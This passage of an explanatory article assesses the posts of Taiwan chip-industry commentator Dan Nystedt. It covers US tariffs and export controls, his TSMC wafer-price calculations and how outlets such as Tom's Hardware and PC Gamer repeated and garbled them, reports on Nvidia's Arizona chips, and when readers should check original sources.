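- A 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods, due to start on 24 July 2026. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the rate was not final and would depend on an American investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reported. Taiwanese analysts quoted in TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) expected little effect on advanced chips even if the investigation reached the industry.
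- A 15% duty on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers and solar panels, due to start on 4 December 2026. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*, reports that chip companies with American investments can get exemptions.

All of this supports Nystedt more than it might seem to. Even an administration that strongly favors tariffs has so far exempted the chips the country's AI industry needs, presumably because it also thinks taxing them would do harm. His "almost always" allows for a tariff threat that works, but threats work only while companies believe them, and every exemption makes the next threat a little less believable.

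### Chip-design software and rare earths

Nystedt's comment on export controls in May 2025 was more tentative. Washington had just told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. Engineers use this software to lay out and check the billions of transistors on a chip. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, all based in the United States, dominate the market. Nystedt suggested that the licences might be a response to China's controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts. China had begun requiring export licences for several of these metals that April.

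If he was right, Washington was using the software rule as leverage and would drop it once rare earth shipments started. It would have no reason to drop the rule if it wanted to hold back Chinese chip design permanently.

Washington dropped the licence requirement within about six weeks. American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June and agreed on a framework under which China would approve rare-earth exports. Lutnick said then that the United States had imposed some measures when the rare earths were not coming, and that people should expect it to remove them. In early July the three software companies announced that the requirement was gone.

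That is about as much confirmation as a guess like this can get. Lutnick's remark is stronger evidence than the ending, because it concerns why the measures began, and a government can impose a rule for one reason and later trade it away for another. But he was speaking about a group of measures, and some officials may have wanted the software rule for its own sake.

Most of Nystedt's posts about export controls pass on news and other people's findings rather than argue a position. In October 2025 he relayed the findings of a House of Representatives report on sales of chipmaking tools to China. He has also posted press summaries about the H200, an Nvidia AI chip that Washington first kept out of China and later agreed to let Nvidia sell there. These posts don't show whether he wants tighter or looser controls, so quoting them as his opinion would be a mistake. His guess about the software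 licences doesn't show this either, because it concerns Washington's motive, not whether the policy was wise.

He has no known post on the American chip rule of November 2026 and no known public statement on AI safety beyond hardware and trade, but this doesn't indicate his position on either.

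## Who cites his posts, and how far can readers rely on them?

Hardware sites cite Nystedt mainly for numbers about TSMC, while newsletters and podcasts seek his opinions. His summaries of press reports spread mostly through copying. AI Gossip reposts them, and texxr.com, an online archive, held 123 of his posts by March 2026, alongside headlines from Reuters, Bloomberg and other news outlets. A news aggregator probably selected those posts as commentary on the day's stories. The most likely one is Techmeme, a technology news site that lists posts from X under its headlines, but this is a guess. Whoever chose the posts presumably found them timely, but their selection doesn't show that anyone checked them.

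In early 2024, Anton Shilov in Tom's Hardware (*TSMC's average wafer price jumped 22% in one year*) and Jeremy Laird in PC Gamer (*TSMC's upcoming 2nm chip tech*) both cited Nystedt for the average price of a TSMC wafer. Other outlets have used his posts in other ways.

| Who cites him | For what | Kind of citation |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Average wafer price, and why it rose | Calculation and explanation |
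| PC Gamer | The same price over several years | Calculation |
| UncoverAlpha | Samsung's 3nm technology, the cost of changing foundry, pricing power | Opinion, with some figures |
| insideHPC | US–China rivalry and supply chains | Opinion |
| Wccftech | Whether Tesla could build a fab | Opinion |
| Domino Theory | Why TSMC starts new processes in Taiwan | Explanation |

None of the six cites him for a translation, although a large share of his posts summarize press reports. A journalist who learns about a Taiwanese report from Nystedt can link to the newspaper without mentioning him, so he may well have more influence than the citations suggest.

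### From TSMC's accounts to the price of a graphics card

The wafer price is a good test of what happens to his work once other people use it, because the raw numbers are public. Every quarter TSMC publishes its revenue and the number of wafers it shipped, counting smaller wafers as fractions of a standard 300-millimetre one. Nystedt divided revenue by wafers shipped. For the last quarter of 2022, $19.93 billion ÷ 3.702 million wafers is $5,384 per wafer, the figure he gave.

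For the last quarter of 2023, the same division gives $6,635 ($19.62 billion ÷ 2.957 million), but Nystedt had $6,611. He seems to have converted TSMC's revenue of NT$625.53 billion at a round NT$32 to the US dollar, which produces his figure. The 0.4% difference hardly matters.

More importantly, TSMC's revenue includes packaging, testing and the masks that carry a chip's pattern, as well as wafers. If the non-wafer items make up an eighth of the total, which is about their usual share, the average wafer sold for closer to $5,800. The growth rate still holds as long as that share doesn't change much from year to year.

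Nystedt attributed the increase to TSMC's new 3nm process, which explains about half of it. In that quarter 3nm brought in 15% of wafer revenue, up from almost nothing a year earlier, and Shilov reports analysts' estimates that TSMC might charge as much as $20,000 for a 3nm wafer. If wafers made up seven eighths of TSMC's revenue, or about $17.2 billion, 3nm brought in nearly $2.6 billion. At $20,000 each, that is about 129,000 wafers, or 4% of those TSMC shipped. The other wafers average around $5,160, which is still nearly 10% more than the $4,710 average for all wafers a year earlier. So 3nm accounts for a little over half of the increase, and less if the real price was below $20,000.

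The slump in demand probably explains some of the rest. TSMC shipped 20% fewer wafers than a year earlier, and if the lost sales were mostly of cheaper wafers, average revenue per wafer would rise even if no customer paid more. TSMC may have raised some prices too, but its gross margin fell over the year from 62.2% to 53.0%, so it had not gained power over its customers. In 2025, revenue per wafer and margins rose together, so those figures are better evidence for Nystedt's argument about pricing power.

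Shilov kept Nystedt's explanation and both of his prices. He also added some mistakes of his own:

- He wrote that TSMC had shipped "2,957 million" wafers, which is a thousand times too many. At 130 large chips per wafer, that would be 384 billion chips a quarter, enough even for Musk.
- He put 5nm at 39% of wafer revenue. His own dollar figure for 5nm works out at 35%, and so does the total he gives for the three newest processes.
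- He calculated each process's sales by multiplying its share of wafer revenue by TSMC's total revenue, which makes all of them too high.

A reader pointed out the first mistake in the comments, but the article still has the wrong number. Another reader defended the comma as European usage, and a third confirmed the mistake by checking TSMC's slide, where the unit is "kpcs", or thousands of pieces.

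The headline also combines Nystedt's calculation with a separate one by Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein. Rasgon was writing about the whole chip industry, which shipped fewer chips in 2023 than in 2019 but charged much more for them. By his calculation, higher prices accounted for "more than all" of the industry's growth, not "nearly all" as in the headline. A hasty reader could easily credit Nystedt with a claim about the whole industry when he had looked at only one company.

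Laird's article for PC Gamer is further removed from the source. It reprints Nystedt's chart and reports that the average wafer price nearly doubled, from about $3,500 to just under $7,000, but leaves out when the increase began. TSMC's revenue and shipments for 2019 give an average of roughly $3,400, so the chart probably starts around then. In that case, the price rose about 17% a year for four years. Laird also repeats the figure of "2,957 million" wafers, and finds it intriguing that prices rose while volumes fell. The falling volumes may partly explain the rise in the average.

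He also calls the figure the "cost" of a wafer. It is what Nvidia or AMD pays, but TSMC's own cost was less than half of it.

Laird used all this to argue that graphics cards would stay expensive. He was probably right, but the average wafer price is poor evidence for it, because it combines the newest wafers with those made using decades-old processes. If 130 graphics chips fit on a wafer, each costs about $51 at the average price and $154 at $20,000 a wafer, before accounting for defective chips. Only the second figure, which doesn't come from Nystedt, is relevant to someone buying a new graphics card.

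### The first Nvidia chips from Arizona

His press summaries are harder to follow in this way, but one from June 2025 can be compared with a later Nvidia announcement. In it, Nystedt passed on a Commercial Times report that TSMC's Arizona plant had produced its first chips for Apple, AMD and Nvidia. Four months later, in *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*, Nvidia celebrated the first American-made wafer of Blackwell, its main line of AI chips at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia begins volume production of Blackwell chips in TSMC's Arizona fab* (2025) dates the announcement to 17 October.

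The June chips most likely came from trial production, which would explain the conflicting "firsts". A fab usually makes test wafers for months before a customer approves volume production, and a newspaper could fairly call those the first chips.

Nvidia was not very careful with the word either. Its announcement quotes Ray Chuang, the head of TSMC Arizona, on "delivering the first U.S.-made NVIDIA Blackwell chip", but it also says the wafer still had to be etched and diced, so the chip didn't exist yet. The announcement marked a ceremonial milestone and can't be used to show that the Commercial Times was mistaken.

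The summary was probably right about Nvidia, but Nvidia's announcement doesn't confirm the summary's claims about Apple or AMD. Anyone who took the June post to mean that Arizona was already making AI chips in quantity was about four months early. In October, Arizona still depended on Taiwan to package its chips.

### Samsung's 3nm choice and the cost of leaving TSMC

UncoverAlpha cites Nystedt as a named expert, based on a recorded interview and his more than two decades in Taipei. The newsletter's author, who discloses owning TSMC stock, was making the case for investing in the company. Nystedt's remarks on pricing power come at the end, after a section arguing that the shares were not expensive.

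One of his opinions concerns Samsung. A transistor's gate switches the current on and off. In the older design, FinFET, the gate wraps around three sides of a thin fin of silicon. In the newer design, gate-all-around, it surrounds the channel completely, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Samsung adopted gate-all-around at 3nm and had a lot of trouble with it. TSMC stayed with FinFET for one more generation, and its 3nm process succeeded.

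Nystedt told the newsletter that he seriously doubted any of Samsung's customers had asked for the change, since they knew and trusted FinFET. He thought Samsung wanted to say it got there first. This is believable because Samsung did advertise being first, but it is a guess about motive, and he doesn't cite a customer or anyone at Samsung.

There is also a good engineering reason for Samsung's early move to gate-all-around. The whole industry expected to need the design soon, and TSMC switched to it at 2nm. A company that was behind might reasonably choose to struggle with it early, hoping to be better at it when everybody else had to start. The move went badly for Samsung at 3nm, but that doesn't make it a publicity stunt. The newsletter uses Nystedt's opinion to support a more general claim, that TSMC listens to its customers and its rivals don't, but his opinion is rather weak evidence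 for that.

The other claim is that moving a 2nm design to another company's fab costs $800 million. UncoverAlpha gives no source for this and doesn't quote Nystedt's exact words. The figure looks too high. International Business Strategies, a consultancy whose estimates circulate widely in the industry, has put the cost of designing a complete 2nm chip at about $725 million. Moving an existing design should cost less than designing a new one. It requires redoing the physical layout and testing everything again, which is very expensive, but the architecture and much of the software carry over.

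He may have been talking about the cost of a whole new design, or the newsletter may have shortened what he said. Readers can rely on the general point that changing foundries is slow and costly, but they should listen to the interview before repeating the $800 million figure.

He was more accurate about TSMC's punctuality. He was one of several people who told UncoverAlpha that TSMC keeps to the schedules it publishes for new processes. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, Wei had promised in early 2024 that 2nm would reach volume production in 2025. TSMC narrowly met that schedule, starting in the last quarter of the year.

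That is one of his few predictions that readers can check, because he rarely attaches a date or a number to a forecast. This makes it hard to prove him wrong, but it also means he has no real track record as a forecaster, good or bad. His interview with insideHPC might contain more checkable predictions, but the podcast's page has no transcript, so readers would have to listen to it to find out.

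### Holdings and corrections

TriOrient invests in the market Nystedt writes about. As far as is known, neither he nor the firm has publicly listed any holdings, so readers can't tell whether he or the family he works for owns shares in the companies he posts about. There is no evidence that any such holding has affected a post.

He would also find it hard to gain much by distorting the numbers. TSMC's market value was around $740 billion in Taiwan when UncoverAlpha interviewed him, and a positive post is unlikely to move the share price of a company that size. His figures for TSMC come from public accounts, so anyone can check them. Any bias would more likely appear in his choice of newspaper stories to share, and that would be hard to detect without reading all the ones he left out. A disclosure like the newsletter author's would help and would take him little effort.

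Uncorrected errors are a bigger practical problem. Nystedt is not known to have corrected the double counting in his "Big 6" totals or the growth rate in his April 2026 thread that mixed two currencies. Both are honest mistakes that a careful editor would probably have caught, but he doesn't have an editor. Even if he corrects a post, the copies on other sites don't change.

### When to go to the original

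Nystedt knows Chinese and spent years as a reporter, so he is a good guide to what the Taiwanese business press is covering, and his posts are usually enough for that purpose. He is also quick and generally accurate with company figures. But anyone who wants to publish or invest based on a TSMC figure should check it in the company's quarterly management report, which is short and in English. It gives revenue in Taiwan and U.S. dollars, wafer shipments, and each process's share of wafer revenue.

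A press summary about hiring, private negotiations or a rival's production problems needs more care, because no filing will confirm it. When he links to the article, the most useful detail to check is the newspaper's source. A named executive is much better evidence than "supply chain sources", and a machine translation is good enough to show which it was. A post with neither a link nor an outlet's name is a lead to follow up, and it shouldn't be the only source for anything important.
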